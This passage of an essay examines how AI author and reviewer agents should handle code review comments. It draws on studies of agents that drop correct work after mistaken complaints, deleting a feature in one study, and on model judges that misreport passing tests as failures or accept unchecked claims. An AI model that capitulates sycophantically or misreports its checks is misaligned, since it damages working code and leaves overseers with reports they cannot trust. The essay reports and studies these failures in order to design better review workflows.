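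Changing how the orchestrator presents a disagreement may help more. Kim and Khashabi also showed models the two answers side by side and asked which was more accurate, instead of presenting one as a challenge from a user. GPT-4.1's rate of dropping a right answer fell to 13.4%, from 23.5% when a user's challenge included full reasoning. Across the eight models, the side-by-side version gave the best balance of good and bad switches, although GPT-4o mini did worse with it. For a disputed comment, an orchestrator could give a fresh model the original code and the proposed edit as two alternatives.

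### A reviewer and a critic

Qiu and Gill's *Adversarial Review* more directly tests the reviewer's duty to justify its comments, because the reviewer agent must defend them against a critic agent or drop them. In principle, this is the same second look that Google asks of reviewers, but with a critic always there to challenge the reviewer.

The version with the critic didn't work well at first. When Qiu and Gill compared six methods, its F1 for review quality fell to 0.457. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the reviewer finds most of the problems and raises few false ones. One cause was the kind of exchange described earlier, in which the critic agent gave up a real bug after a confident rebuttal from the reviewer agent. The rebuttal cited no code and stated a reason at most, but the critic agent treated it as proof.

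Qiu and Gill then limited the agents to three permitted verdicts, and F1 rose to 0.533. That is a useful gain from a simple rule. The rule probably helps because an agent that must choose a verdict can't drift into agreement through polite conversation. But the judge that computes F1 rewards comments for resembling those of human reviewers, so a reviewer agent gets no credit for finding a bug that the humans missed. The gain could partly reflect comments that sound more human.

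A fixed list of verdicts also helps only if the models use all of it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that model judges allowed to return a neutral verdict on mixed evidence did so too rarely. In one version, each judge first listed the evidence on both sides, and many then ruled for one side despite the counterevidence they had just listed. A reviewer agent could likewise cite the line that refutes its comment and still uphold the comment.

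Judges can also accept an argument without checking it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes judges that repeated a debater's claim as though they had verified it, and others that accepted an incorrect defence from the model whose answer was in dispute. One model, gpt-oss, did its own checking when it saw only one side's case but took shortcuts when it had opening statements from both. Adding a critic agent gives the other agents more text to rely on, so they may do less checking.

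### From arguments to checks

A citation requirement would stop some bad comments before they reached an author. Cynthia and colleagues describe a review agent that warned that a change had removed required Java setup steps and would break the build. The developer replied that the steps had never existed. If the orchestrator had required the agent to quote the deleted lines and checked the quotation against the diff, it would have rejected the comment automatically.

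Citations are less help when the code looks right. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch for the web framework Django that was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. The patch tested whether the value was in `(True, False)`, which seems correct. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still got through. A reviewer who explained this could start an argument about Python, but running the code with the value 1 would settle it.

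Guo and colleagues measured how much such checks help reviewer agents. They asked six models to accept or reject patches written by GPT-5.4. When they supplied organised but unverified notes on the requirements and on what might be missing, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the acceptable ones. When they then supplied the results of the benchmark's official tests, GPT-4.1 judged all 122 patches correctly. Five of the six models improved on both measures. The exception, Qwen-2.5-72B, caught more defects but still rejected 47% of the acceptable patches.

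The official tests are in effect an answer key, which a working team doesn't have, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write tests and kept only those that failed on the code before the patch. When one of these tests still failed after the patch, the patch was defective 82% of the time. This is weak evidence, because about 74% of all the patches in the set were defective. A passing test was even weaker evidence, since only 30% of the patches that passed were correct. So a test written by a reviewer agent is open to challenge like any other comment, and the author should check what it expects before changing the code to satisfy it.

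The orchestrator should also read the test result itself. Guo and colleagues examined cases in which model reviewers had wrongly rejected patches despite good official results, and found that the models had misread the evidence and reported passing tests as failures.

It also matters when an agent records its evidence. In Bui's experiments with reports and calculations, agents dropped or damaged correct work after 54.7% of mistaken complaints. The rate fell to 12.0% when they wrote down their claims and confidence before reading the complaint and had a rule for using that record. It was 45.3% when they wrote the same record after reading the complaint. When a complaint was valid, agents that wrote the record first still fixed 23 of 25 flawed pieces of work, compared with 24 without the record.

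Bui tested this approach on agents defending their own work, but it also seems worth trying with reviewer agents defending their comments. The orchestrator would require the reviewer agent to submit evidence with its original comment, then return that evidence to it with the author's reply. The reviewer agent could then compare the reply with its earlier findings instead of writing a new justification under pressure.

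Requiring evidence in every comment can backfire, however. When Bui's agents had to supply evidence for answers they had no tools to check, they often wrote filler such as "checked manually", and accuracy fell slightly. Requiring a demonstration for every blocking comment would also exclude warnings about future consequences, which experienced human reviewers are more likely to give. A better rule would match the evidence to the claim. If a reviewer agent says the code misbehaves, it should show an input that triggers the misbehaviour. If it says the code breaks a project rule, it should quote the rule. If it can only offer a judgement about design, it should say so, and the team can decide whose judgement counts.

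### Comments A and B at each grade

Comment A already gives a reason, that `url` might be null. A reviewer agent could easily turn it into a citation: "Line 1 gives `url` no default value, so a caller can pass null, and line 6 passes `url` straight to `fetchFile`." Both lines match the description, so an orchestrator that checked the citation against the file would find nothing wrong, and the citation might well persuade an author agent. The comment is still mistaken because it leaves out line 2.

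The reviewer agent would have a harder time defending A if it had to cite every line between the start of the function and the supposed failure, because it would have to include line 2, which returns before the program reaches line 6. Requiring a failing test would be simpler still. Calling `download(null)` returns null without calling `fetchFile`, so a reviewer agent that tried to write the test would discover that A was wrong.

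If A reaches the author agent anyway and the author agent points to line 2, the reviewer agent has to drop the comment or show how a null value could get past that line. It can't show that, since nothing changes `url` between lines 2 and 6. It might answer instead that an extra check is good practice. That is a new comment with a different reason, and it no longer claims there is a bug. The orchestrator shouldn't let it keep the old comment's blocking label.

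Comment B gets stronger at each grade. As a bare demand, "Please fix line 9" could lead an author agent to rewrite the error handling and leave the count wrong. The stated reason points the agent to the number of retries, and the citation lets it trace `n` through the loop. The demonstration shows that `download` calls `fetchFile` three times.

Even then, the author agent could reply that three calls is correct. The test can't resolve this, because the reviewer agent wrote its own reading of the task into the expected result. The reviewer agent also has to quote the task's instruction to *retry* a failed download up to three times. With both the quotation and the test, the author agent can see that `download` should make four calls.

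## What the author owes in reply: checking, answering and declining

A reviewer's evidence helps only if the author examines it. Google's *How to handle reviewer comments* gives authors four duties, which make most sense in this order:

1. Understand what the comment asks for. If it's unclear, ask the reviewer.
2. Work out whether the reviewer is correct, and make the edit if so.
3. If the comment shows that the code confused the reviewer, make the code clearer, or add a code comment where that isn't possible.
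4. If none of this calls for an edit, reply with reasons.

An author can fail the first duty by agreeing too quickly. *Too Many Comments on Your Code Reviews?*, one of Google's Testing on the Toilet advice sheets for engineers, tells authors not to make an edit they don't understand the reason for, and to ask the reviewer instead. By that standard, an author who adds the null check from comment A without knowing why has made a mistake, even though the extra check is harmless.

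There are two versions of the second duty. Google's page uses the heading "Think for Yourself", and the author's first question is "Is the reviewer correct?" Advinans' *How to handle reviewer comments*, a fork (a copy that another organisation maintains), uses the heading "Think Collaboratively", and the first question is whether the author understands the request. Tidyverse's *Handling reviewer comments*, an adaptation for a family of R packages, also has the collaborative heading. Two organisations are unlikely to have invented the same heading, so Google probably wrote both versions, but the pages are undated, so it is unclear which is current.

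The collaborative version adds a bad sample reply, "No, I'm not going to do that," and a good one that explains why the author chose X over Y, then asks whether the reviewer sees the trade-offs differently. This is sound advice for an irritated person, but "Think for Yourself" is safer for an author agent, because the collaborative version deals with disagreement only once the author has noticed it. An agent could understand comment A perfectly, raise no objection and add the check. Asking whether the reviewer is correct, as "Think for Yourself" advises, at least makes the agent go back to the code, where it can find line 2.

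Google wrote both versions to restrain people who reject comments too readily. It warns that authors who have just finished a change easily assume the comments are wrong. Coding agents more often accept comments too readily, so a team that pastes this page into an agent's instructions gives the agent the right question but also encourages that mistake.

### Where the answer should go

Google wants authors to clear up a reviewer's confusion in the code itself, because later readers won't see the review thread. A clearer variable name may be enough. The author should rely on an explanation in the review tool only if a code comment seems pointless.

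The Linux kernel documentation's *Followthrough* has a stricter form of this advice. It cites a suggestion from Andrew Morton, who looks after the kernel's memory-management code, that every review comment that doesn't change the code should produce a code comment instead. A revision of the kernel's instructions for contributors, posted to the kernel's mailing list (LKML, 2014), also allows an entry in the changelog, the author's summary of what changed between versions, in place of a code comment.

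Agents have an extra reason to follow this advice, because a new author or reviewer agent may never see the old thread but will see the code. If `download` needed its one-second wait because the server blocks faster callers, a code comment on line 10 would stop the next reviewer agent from proposing removing the wait.

Morton's rule assumes that a puzzled reviewer is representative of future readers. That assumption is less safe when the reviewer is a model that produces many mistaken comments. A code comment on line 6 explaining that line 2 has already checked for null would be clutter, since any reader can see line 2. The changelog is a better place for most answers to mistaken comments, because the next reviewer can find them there without making the code longer. A test can be better still, since a test that `download(null)` returns null answers comment A and also fails if a later agent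 deletes line 2.

### Why silence is worse than refusal

The nixpkgs project requires authors to acknowledge every suggestion, blocking or not, before the merge. Under the rule Walther added, applying a suggestion counts as acknowledging it, but an author who rejects one must do so explicitly. This makes sense because a rejection, unlike an edit, doesn't show up in the next version.

An author who doesn't reply to a comment may have missed it, forgotten it or rejected it for a good reason. The reviewer can't tell which, and has to ask again or let a possible defect through. If the author explicitly refuses, the reviewer can contest the decision. The kernel documentation calls ignoring comments a fatal mistake, and warns that authors who repost patches without answering comments tend to get nowhere. It also advises authors to remind reviewers of earlier issues and explain how they dealt with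 each one, since reviewers won't remember the details.

An orchestrator can enforce the duty to acknowledge with a short program that numbers each comment and rejects any new version that leaves one without an edit or a reply. The program shouldn't count every edit as an answer, though. An author agent could respond to comment B by rewriting the error handling, and the program would register an edit near line 9 whether or not the edit addressed the comment.

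Nimmala (2026), in *Code Review Responses*, a post for Google's testing blog, suggests a better standard for replies. The author should ask whether the edit and the thread make it completely obvious how the author dealt with the comment. If not, "Done" isn't enough. When a reviewer worries about unhandled edge cases, for instance, "Updated" helps less than a reply that names the new checks for null, empty and negative inputs and says that each has a test. An orchestrator could ask an author agent for the same details and confirm that the tests exist.

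Refusals are harder for agents to write well, because a good reason for refusing may not be in the repository. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* found that 23.7% of the CodeRabbit comments that developers rejected concerned a deliberate trade-off, where the developers had knowingly chosen less than ideal code. Only 4.7% of the rejected comments were redundant, like comment A, and 10.0% were out of scope, like comment D. An author agent can refute a redundant comment by reading the code, but it can defend a trade-off only if it made the choice in the same session or somebody wrote the reason down.

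### Must authors answer an AI reviewer?

In March 2026, kernel developers argued about whether patch authors must also respond to machine reviewers. Sashiko, an AI system that reviews kernel patches, had raised questions about a set of patches by Lorenzo Stoakes, who also reviews memory-management code. Stoakes (2026) then objected, in *mm/huge_memory*, to a new policy under which Morton intended to apply no patches until all of Sashiko's questions were "resolved or convincingly refuted".

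Morton had emailed authors to point them to Sashiko's comments, and counted 22 replies that changes were needed and 2 that none were. Stoakes pointed out that at least ten more emails had drawn no reply, and that a reply agreeing to changes meant only that at least one comment on a set of patches was right. Stoakes estimated that about half of the individual comments were valid. Morton's count also relies on an author's agreement as proof that Sashiko was correct, so any author who simply gave in would raise the score.

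Morton and Stoakes both accepted that half of the reviewer's comments might be wrong. Morton thought a 50% hit rate easily justified the time spent checking, even if it meant merging less code into the kernel. Stoakes thought the reviewer could create endless work by raising new points each time someone ran it, and that newcomers might repeatedly revise their patches to satisfy hallucinated comments until a human reviewer told them to stop.

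Roman Gushchin, who develops Sashiko, took a middle position. Because Sashiko's output varies from run to run, he thought it unreasonable to demand that authors address everything, but reasonable to expect them to address critical and high-severity concerns. Stoakes wanted experienced maintainers to decide which of those deserved attention.

An author agent can answer fifty comments without working a thirteen-hour day, so Stoakes's objection about workload matters much less. The other objections get stronger, because an author agent resembles the newcomer who keeps revising, and an automated loop can rerun the reviewer agent all night. An orchestrator that requires an answer to every comment should therefore limit which comments it accepts. After the first full review, it could accept new comments only if they concern lines that have changed since or come with a failing test.

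The duty to answer also assumes that someone reads the answer. Morton asked whether Sashiko could read a justification in the changelog and drop its complaint. A kernel developer who went through Sashiko's comments in June found that it sometimes objected even when the explanation was in the commit log, and wrote in *Re* (2026) that it was a pity there was no way to respond. Until a reviewer agent reads replies, a refutation is useful only to the people and programs that decide on the merge.

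Buchwitz (2026) proposed a patch to the kernel's networking documentation that would make contributors responsible for checking AI reviews. The patch was meant to let them know that they can check and answer these reviews directly, and its draft text asked them to address the valid findings before a maintainer had to repeat them. One developer replied on LKML that less experienced contributors might work on findings that weren't valid.

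Readers of LWN, a Linux news site, discussed the same risk in *False positive identification rate* (2026). One of them, iabervon, noted that people usually treat a reviewer's false alarms as a harmless nuisance because they assume the author won't act on them. If authors do act on convincing false alarms, a reviewer that finds half of the bugs could still make the code worse. Another reader, Paf, thought the worry was overblown, having never seen Sashiko wrongly insist on a fix. Both could be right about their own case, because a kernel developer who knows the code filters the comments and an author agent may not.

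A January draft of kernel developers' guidelines for tool-generated contributions, *[PATCH] [v5] Documentation*, asks the person submitting an agent's code to understand all of it and be ready to respond to review. If a team uses agents as both author and reviewer, no person has that responsibility, so the team must build the checking into the agents' workflow.

### A set of instructions for author agents

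The clearest direct transfer of these norms to agents is "receiving-code-review", a skill in the popular Superpowers collection. A skill is a file of instructions that a coding agent loads when it needs them. VibeIndex's *receiving-code-review* lists six steps: read, understand, verify, evaluate, respond and implement. The copy of the text at *receiving-code-review* requires the agent to read all the feedback before reacting, restate the request in its own words or ask about it, check it against the code, and judge whether it is sound for this particular codebase. The agent responds only after these steps, and edits the code last.

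The steps follow Google's duties closely, but the skill's author was plainly worried about a different fault, performative agreement, which is banned in a section headed "Forbidden Responses". When a comment is right, the agent should acknowledge it by describing what it changed instead of expressing gratitude. Banning effusive phrases is easy to enforce and may save some reading, but the verification step matters more, because an agent can leave out the compliment and still make the wrong edit.

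According to skills.sh's *receiving-code-review*, the agent should push back when a suggestion would break something, lacks context, conflicts with an established decision or violates YAGNI ("you aren't gonna need it"), a programmers' maxim against building features before anyone wants them. Comment D clearly violates this maxim. When several comments are valid, the agent should address the blocking ones first and test each fix separately, so that it can tell which fix broke something.

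The skill also has separate sections for feedback from "your human partner", whom VibeIndex describes as trusted, and from external reviewers. The distinction makes sense where the partner decides what the software should do. If the partner asks for the configurable waiting in comment D, the request is no longer out of scope. But comment A is wrong whoever writes it, and an agent that verifies less carefully when it trusts the commenter will add the redundant check. A team of agents also needs to decide which section applies to its reviewer agent. The external one seems the better fit, since a reviewer agent has no authority to change the task.

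The skill is popular, with about 235,600 installations on skills.sh, but neither that listing nor VibeIndex's reports a test comparing agents with and without it. The nearest evidence comes from an instruction that Bui used for comparison, which told agents to rerun the relevant tests before replying and to change only what the results showed to be broken. In coding sessions with a mixture of valid and mistaken complaints, false reversals fell from 12 in 94 to 7 in 80. But the agents also fixed fewer of the reported bugs, 16 of 42 instead of 25 of 45, and finished 22 of 80 tasks instead of 35. An agent's existing tests may all pass while the reported bug remains, because nobody wrote a test for that case. "Verify" therefore has to include writing the missing test, or agents can end up rejecting valid complaints.

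### Writing the record before reading the criticism

Bui's own method, Thinking-in-Bets, is the early record from the last section, which the agent writes privately before it sees the next message. Beside each claim it puts the supporting evidence, such as a passing test, and its confidence from 0 to 1. It also lists approaches that it has already rejected, so that it doesn't drift back to them. When a complaint arrives, the agent works out which claims it concerns and chooses among four responses:

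- If confidence in the claim is at least 0.5 and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed.
- If confidence is at least 0.5 and the complaint is specific, it checks the reported failure and edits only if the check finds a fault.
- If confidence is below 0.5 and the complaint is vague, it asks one question before editing when several claims could be the target.
- If confidence is below 0.5 and the complaint is specific, it fixes that claim and leaves the rest alone.

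In one of Bui's sessions, Gemini 3.8 Flash had added a cookie-handling class to a web library, and all 153 hidden tests passed. The user then complained that the cookie handling didn't seem right and told it to start again. The ordinary agent apologised, rewrote the code and broke three tests. The agent with a record had noted a passing test for that behaviour, so it kept the code, explained how it worked and asked which case needed changing.

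When agents had a record, they reversed only 1 of 6,130 correct judgements about finished patches, compared with the 12.2% mentioned earlier. But an agent that ignored every complaint would score perfectly on this measure. A much simpler instruction, to stand firm unless the reply contained new evidence, also achieved most of the gain. In a separate comparison on one set of patches, that instruction cut 3.5 Flash's reversals from 15.5% to 2.5%, while the record cut them to 0.6%. On 3.8 Flash, the simple instruction did slightly better than the record.

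The results were more mixed when agents wrote code over several turns and a simulated user sent mistaken complaints:

| Gemini model | Needless edits: ordinary → with record | Tasks passed: ordinary → with record |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.6% → 59.1% | 45% → 20% |
| 3.5 Flash | 56.0% → 25.0% | 20% → 15% |
| 3.6 Flash | 75.0% → 45.5% | 45% → 25% |
| 3.8 Flash | 80.0% → 50.0% | 55% → 70% |
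| 4.0 Argon | 57.9% → 22.9% | 30% → 35% |

Bui's headline range, a fall from 56–80% to 23–50%, leaves out Flash-Lite, which made more needless edits with a record. With a record, the two strongest models passed more tasks and the three weaker ones passed fewer. The samples are small, with 20 tasks per method on each Flash model and 40 trials on Argon, so the gain for 3.8 Flash is only three tasks, from 11 to 14.

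The needless edits seldom broke anything. The ordinary 3.8 Flash agent edited its code after 16 of 20 mistaken complaints, and one of those edits was a false reversal. Argon edited its code after 22 of 38, and three of those edits were false reversals. The share of capitulations that were harmful (h in the earlier arithmetic) was therefore about 6% for 3.8 Flash and 14% for Argon in these runs, well below the one third in the invented example. The main drawback of the needless edits was extra work and extra code to review.

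Agents can make needless edits even when nobody has complained about the code. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers asked three Claude models to review and fix five pull requests that had no faults. Over 25 runs each, Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 edited it in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When the agents also had an automatic checker that reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. The request to fix something seems to have been enough to prompt edits when no outside check reported the code clean.

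### Which valid comments get lost

A rule that protects correct work can also protect bugs. Bui tested this on 3.5 Flash with bug reports that arrived while the code was still unfinished. Agents told to stand firm unless they received new evidence left the code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid reports (54% in Bui's summary). Agents told instead to review their own work before replying left it unchanged after 7 of 10 (70%). With a record, the agent attempted a fix for all 11 reports, but the ordinary agent also attempted one for all 14 of its reports, and both finished 6 of 17 tasks.

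In the experiment closest to code review, a simulated reviewer complained about one requirement after the agents had submitted a patch, and a hidden test determined whether the complaint was valid.

| Gemini model | False reversals after mistaken complaints | Valid complaints that led to no edit | Tasks passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21.2% → 9.1% | 55.3% → 71.1% | 3.6% → 7.3% |
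| 3.5 Flash | 17.0% → 9.4% | 0% → 11.8% | 28.2% → 33.9% |
| 3.6 Flash | 9.1% → 4.3% | 0% → 21.4% | 40.7% → 32.2% |
| 3.8 Flash | 16.7% → 0% | 16.7% → 38.5% | 13.5% → 26.4% |

With a record, every model made fewer false reversals but ignored more valid complaints. The middle column is based on only 12 to 38 valid complaints per cell, and it understates missed corrections because an agent can edit the code without fixing the bug. Three of the four models still passed more tasks with the record, although for Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash at least half of the difference existed before the complaint. With the simple instruction to stand firm, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash passed 36.7% and 44.1% of tasks, more than with the record.

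So in coding, keeping a record still trades one error against the other, though it may strike a better balance for some models. It also works badly when the agent records guesses as findings. On financial questions, where the smaller models often started with a wrong answer and then received a helpful hint, keeping a record lowered 3.8 Flash's pass rate from 74% to 42%.

The timing result is clearer for reports than for code. Agents reviewing reports gained little from a late record, written after they read the complaint, as the last section described. In coding, 3.8 Flash made needless edits after half of the mistaken complaints, whether the record was late (4 of 8) or early (7 of 14), but it passed 8 of 20 tasks with a late record and 14 with an early one.

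Making a record early doesn't always keep later complaints out of it. In another of Bui's sessions, an agent had met all six goals and rightly left its work unchanged after a vague complaint, but its next record listed the complaint as evidence that the code needed revision. After a second complaint, the agent rewrote the module, and it no longer met five of the six goals. An orchestrator should keep test results and reviewers' opinions in separate fields, so that an unanswered comment can't be recorded as a finding.

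The critics in Bui's study were mostly simulated users who sent a brief objection. Reviewer agents usually name a line and give a reason, so most of their comments would count as "specific". For these comments, the method prescribes a check, so its success depends on how well the author agent checks.

### Permission to object is not enough

The team at OpenAI told its author agent that it could defer comments or push back, and Lopopolo's account suggests that this helped. Bui's experiments didn't test permission alone, but they did test prompts that urged models to resist. The models answered 476 difficult exam questions, half with a valid hint and half with a mistaken one. Four prompts, each urging more stubbornness than the last, made the models reject more of the mistaken hints but also more of the valid ones.

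Stubbornness raised the average of the two success rates there for all four models tested. On 3.8 Flash, for example, the strongest prompt raised it from 71.6% to 79.0%, and the record did no better on that model. The ordinary models were so compliant that making them more stubborn helped overall. But that average gives both kinds of hint equal weight. If 80% of a reviewer agent's comments are valid, the same change could easily do more harm than good.

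An instruction to the author agent should therefore specify when to object and what to do first. It might read: "If the comment describes a failure, reproduce it before editing. If you can't, leave the code alone and report what you ran." The agent can still accept or decline, but it has to do the same work either way. The orchestrator should run the reported test itself and treat "no change needed" as a success, so that the agent doesn't have to produce an edit to finish its job.

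An early record suits code review because the author finishes a version before any comments exist. The orchestrator can require the list of claims with the submission and withhold the review until the list arrives. Bui's method requires one extra model call per turn. Bui also tried writing the record only when the agent's overall confidence was below 0.9, which used 85% fewer tokens for records. With this change, 3.8 Flash fixed 17 of 23 reported bugs instead of 12, but across the four Flash models, agents fixed a smaller share than they did without any record.

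### Replies to the four comments

Suppose the author agent records two claims when it submits the retry change. It claims with confidence 0.95 that a missing address returns null without a download, because it ran `download(null)`. It also claims with confidence 0.8 that a failing download gets three retries, because it read through the loop. The second claim has high confidence but weak evidence, so the agent should be readier to doubt it than a confidence of 0.8 implies.

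After checking, it could reply like this:

- **A**: "No change. Line 2 returns null before line 6 runs, and nothing in between changes `url`. I ran `download(null)` again and it didn't call `fetchFile`. I've added that as a test."
- **B**: "Correct. The count included the first attempt, so there were only two retries. I changed `>=` to `>` on line 9. With a `fetchFile` that always fails, `download` now calls it four times."
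- **C**: "Done. I renamed `n` to `failures` on lines 3, 8 and 9."
- **D**: "Not adding this. The task specifies a one-second wait, and no caller needs another. An owner who wants it can request a separate change."

The reply to A is longer than a person would need. In one of the threads that Cynthia and colleagues studied, a developer dismissed a mistaken grammar complaint by calling it a false positive and quoting the text, which already had the singular form. That was enough because the reviewer could check it at a glance. The author agent adds the test result because an orchestrator can verify it without using a model.

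The author could have declined C, but B is a small reason to accept it. The bug arose because `n` counts failures while `maxRetries` counts retries, and the proposed name makes the difference easier to see. The agent is editing line 9 anyway, so the rename won't add another round of review.

For D, the author agent should search for the function's callers before claiming that none of them needs another waiting scheme. If it finds one that has to wait longer, it should report that caller and ask whether the task should change, but still not add the options on its own authority.

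## Which side prevails by default

An author agent can decline comment D with good reasons, and the reviewer agent may still want the configurable waiting scheme after reading them. The team needs a default rule for whose view prevails when neither agent persuades the other. Without one, the outcome depends on which agent gives in first, and author agents give in easily.

### Google's order of rules

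Google's guide has one rule about the whole change and four about particular disagreements. In order:

1. Reviewers should favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it isn't perfect.
2. Technical facts and data overrule opinions and personal preferences.
3. The style guide settles questions of style. If it doesn't cover a point, the author matches the existing style, and if there is none, the reviewer accepts the author's.
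4. If the author shows that several designs are equally valid, the reviewer accepts the author's choice. Otherwise, standard principles of software design decide.
5. If no other rule applies, the reviewer may ask the author to match the existing codebase, as long as this doesn't make the code less healthy.

Google ranks rule 1 above the rest. It is a compromise between making merging so difficult that developers stop bothering with improvements and letting everything through, which makes the codebase decay through many small declines. A reviewer may still refuse a well-designed feature that doesn't belong in the system. Except in an emergency, nobody should merge a change that makes the code worse.

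Rule 1 also gives an agent loop a stopping point. OpenAI's instruction to keep revising until every agent reviewer was satisfied lacked one, since a reviewer agent can nearly always suggest another improvement.

Applied to the retry change, the rules give these results:

| Comment | Deciding rule | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|
| A (null check) | Facts | The author, because line 2 returns before line 6 runs |
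| B (one retry too few) | Facts | The reviewer, because the function makes three calls and the task needs four |
| C (rename `n`) | Style | The author, unless the style guide or the surrounding code favours longer names |
| D (configurable waiting) | Design | The author, because nobody needs the feature yet |

Rule 2 shows that B is correct, but not that the merge has to wait. Read literally, rule 1 might even allow merging the change with the bug, since two retries are better than none. But setting `maxRetries` to 3 would then produce two retries, and other code would come to depend on the wrong number. It makes little sense to merge first when the fix is one character.

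Comment C may be more than a matter of taste. Google asks reviewers to check that names are clear, and a book chapter by Google tells authors to apply the principle that the customer is always right to reviewers' questions about comprehension. A reviewer who wrote "I took `n` for the number of retries" would be reporting confusion that the author should address. "I'd call this `failures`" is only a preference, which the author may accept but doesn't have to.

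For D, Google tells reviewers to be especially vigilant about over-engineering and to have developers solve the problem they have now. The guide lets a reviewer reject an unwanted feature but doesn't give them the power to demand that a feature be added.

The guide and the chapter differ slightly on the burden of proof in design disputes. Under the guide, the author gets to choose the design by demonstrating that the alternatives are equally valid. Under the chapter, reviewers defer to the author by default and should raise an alternative only if the author's approach is deficient. The chapter's rule suits agents better because a reviewer agent can keep producing alternative designs, and under the guide's rule the author agent would have to answer each one.

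### What happens to contested changes

Projects often merge changes that reviewers disagree about. Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021), in *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, examined 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities whose reviewers give changes positive or negative scores. Between 15% and 37% of the scored revisions received both positive and negative scores. When the opposing scores were equally strong, the project eventually merged the change 71% of the time on average.

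This doesn't mean that authors won 71% of their arguments, because the opposing scores came from reviewers who disagreed with each other, and in Qt's base library authors often addressed the objection by revising the patch. In OpenStack, strongly contested patches more often got through by indirect means, such as merging at a better time. Abandoned patches weren't always rejected on their merits either. Strongly contested patches that failed were more likely than others to have run into outside problems, such as release plans or someone else's solution to the same problem.

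One of the Qt cases resembles comment D. A reviewer approved a patch with a +2, and another blocked it with a −2 because the patch should have covered more. They argued for five days without agreeing. The author never joined in, abandoned the patch a month later and submitted nothing more to that project. Google's rule 1 would have favoured approval if the patch improved the code as it stood, but a −2 blocks a merge whatever a guide recommends. The defaults an orchestrator enforces will likewise override those that are only written down.

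The results also suggest that if an orchestrator discards a change at the first strong objection, it will throw away many changes that people would have found a way to merge. Merging at the first approval would also be a mistake, because the orchestrator would miss later objections. In 70% of the patches with divided scores, the positive scores came before the negative ones, perhaps because reviewers with doubts felt pressed to speak up before the merge. An orchestrator with several reviewer agents should therefore wait for all of them to finish.

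### Is the author closer to the code?

Google advises reviewers to take an author's objection seriously, on the assumption that authors are often closer to the code. An author agent is usually closer, in the sense that it has read files and run commands that a reviewer agent with only the diff has not.

This explains some of the mistakes that reviewer agents make. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* sorts CodeRabbit's false positives by cause. It attributes 43.0% to not understanding the system's overall design or behaviour, and 10.3% to not seeing relevant code in other files. An author who knows the system deserves some deference in these cases. But another 43.4% came from misunderstanding the section under review, as with comment A. Both sides can see that code, so the reviewer can recheck it instead of deferring to the author.

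Closeness to a change can also mislead its author, who may know the plan well but be wrong about what the code does. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a feature to cattrs, a Python library for converting data. While working, the agent wrote that its new code would still call the conversion functions that users had registered. A reviewer agent read that message, tested the claim and found that the new code skipped those functions.

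The reviewer agent found this bug because Luo and colleagues had given it the author's trajectory, the record of an agent's messages, commands and results as it works. They had three coding agents attempt 113 tasks, then compared the 339 resulting changes with reference solutions to draw up a list of 882 problems. Reviewer agents then looked for those problems with different amounts of information:

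| Added to the diff and repository | Listed problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| Full trajectory | 25.9% |
| Only the user's and author agent's messages | 29.0% |
| Questions drawn from the trajectory, with links to the evidence | 30.4% |

The full trajectory helped least, probably because the reviewers opened only about 10% of its text. The list of linked questions helped most, especially with problems that had made the code fail its official tests. The share of those problems that reviewers found rose from 22.9% to 40.4%. The list was also expensive, at a median of $1.13 to $2.06 per review, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the diff alone. Passing on just the messages cost $0.45 to $0.60 and gave most of the overall gain.

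Some of that gain may come from the task description, which reviewers with only the diff didn't receive but the others could read in the trajectory. A reviewer that doesn't know the task asked for three retries has little chance of finding bug B. Luo and colleagues also didn't measure how many comments were wrong, which matters more for a default rule than how many problems the reviewers found. The reviewers did find more problems with nearly the same number of comments. Across the six combinations of author and review tool, they matched 428 of the listed problems in 1,945 comments with the diff alone, and 574 in 1,994 comments with the linked questions.

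It makes sense for human reviewers to defer to the author, who is closer to the work, because the author can't easily pass on everything learned in a week of work. An orchestrator can copy the author agent's messages to the reviewer agent for a few cents, so it should do that first and defer to the author agent only on matters the reviewer agent still can't see.

### Who bears the work?

Google makes the author responsible for fixing a change, so a reviewer who demands edits takes up a colleague's time. Under its review guide, reviewers should insist only if the improvement justifies the extra work. Saving the author's time is a weak reason to defer to an author agent, because an agent's time is less valuable than a person's.

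Somebody still has to maintain whatever the agent adds. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* compared 111 measures of code before and after developers adopted reviewers' suggestions. Suggestions from AI agents were associated with larger increases in size and complexity than suggestions from people. Agents and people may have suggested different kinds of edit, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents' advice was worse. But an edit that takes the author agent no effort can still create work for the next maintainer, and the default should take account of that.

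Google already has a default for automatically generated changes. Its chapter asks reviewers to raise only concerns specific to their own code and not to widen the scope, because the person running the tool may have hundreds of changes in progress. That supports refusing comment D, but not B, when the author is an agent. Google can be lenient about those changes because engineers have already reviewed the process that generates them, whereas nobody has checked an agent's solution to a new task.

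### Fresh eyes and responsibility

Google's chapter also gives a reason to defer to the reviewer, who can look at the code without the author's perspective. Even the best engineer can't do that alone. It's doubtful how far this applies when the author and reviewer are agents running on the same model.

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, every reviewer ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Given only the diff, it found 16% to 17% of the listed problems in its own code, compared with 24% to 28% in code by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. A blind spot shared by writer and reviewer would produce this pattern. But GPT-5.6 Sol's code had only 185 listed problems, against 355 and 342 for the other two models, so those problems may have been harder to find. A second reviewer model would have helped separate the two explanations.

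A fresh review without the trajectory may still be useful, even on the same model. For GPT-5.5's code in one of the review tools, 71 problems turned up both with the diff alone and with the linked questions, 58 only with the questions, and 28 only with the diff alone. Some of the difference is chance, since two runs of one method would also differ. But a team that can run two reviews could reasonably give the trajectory to one reviewer agent and withhold it from the other.

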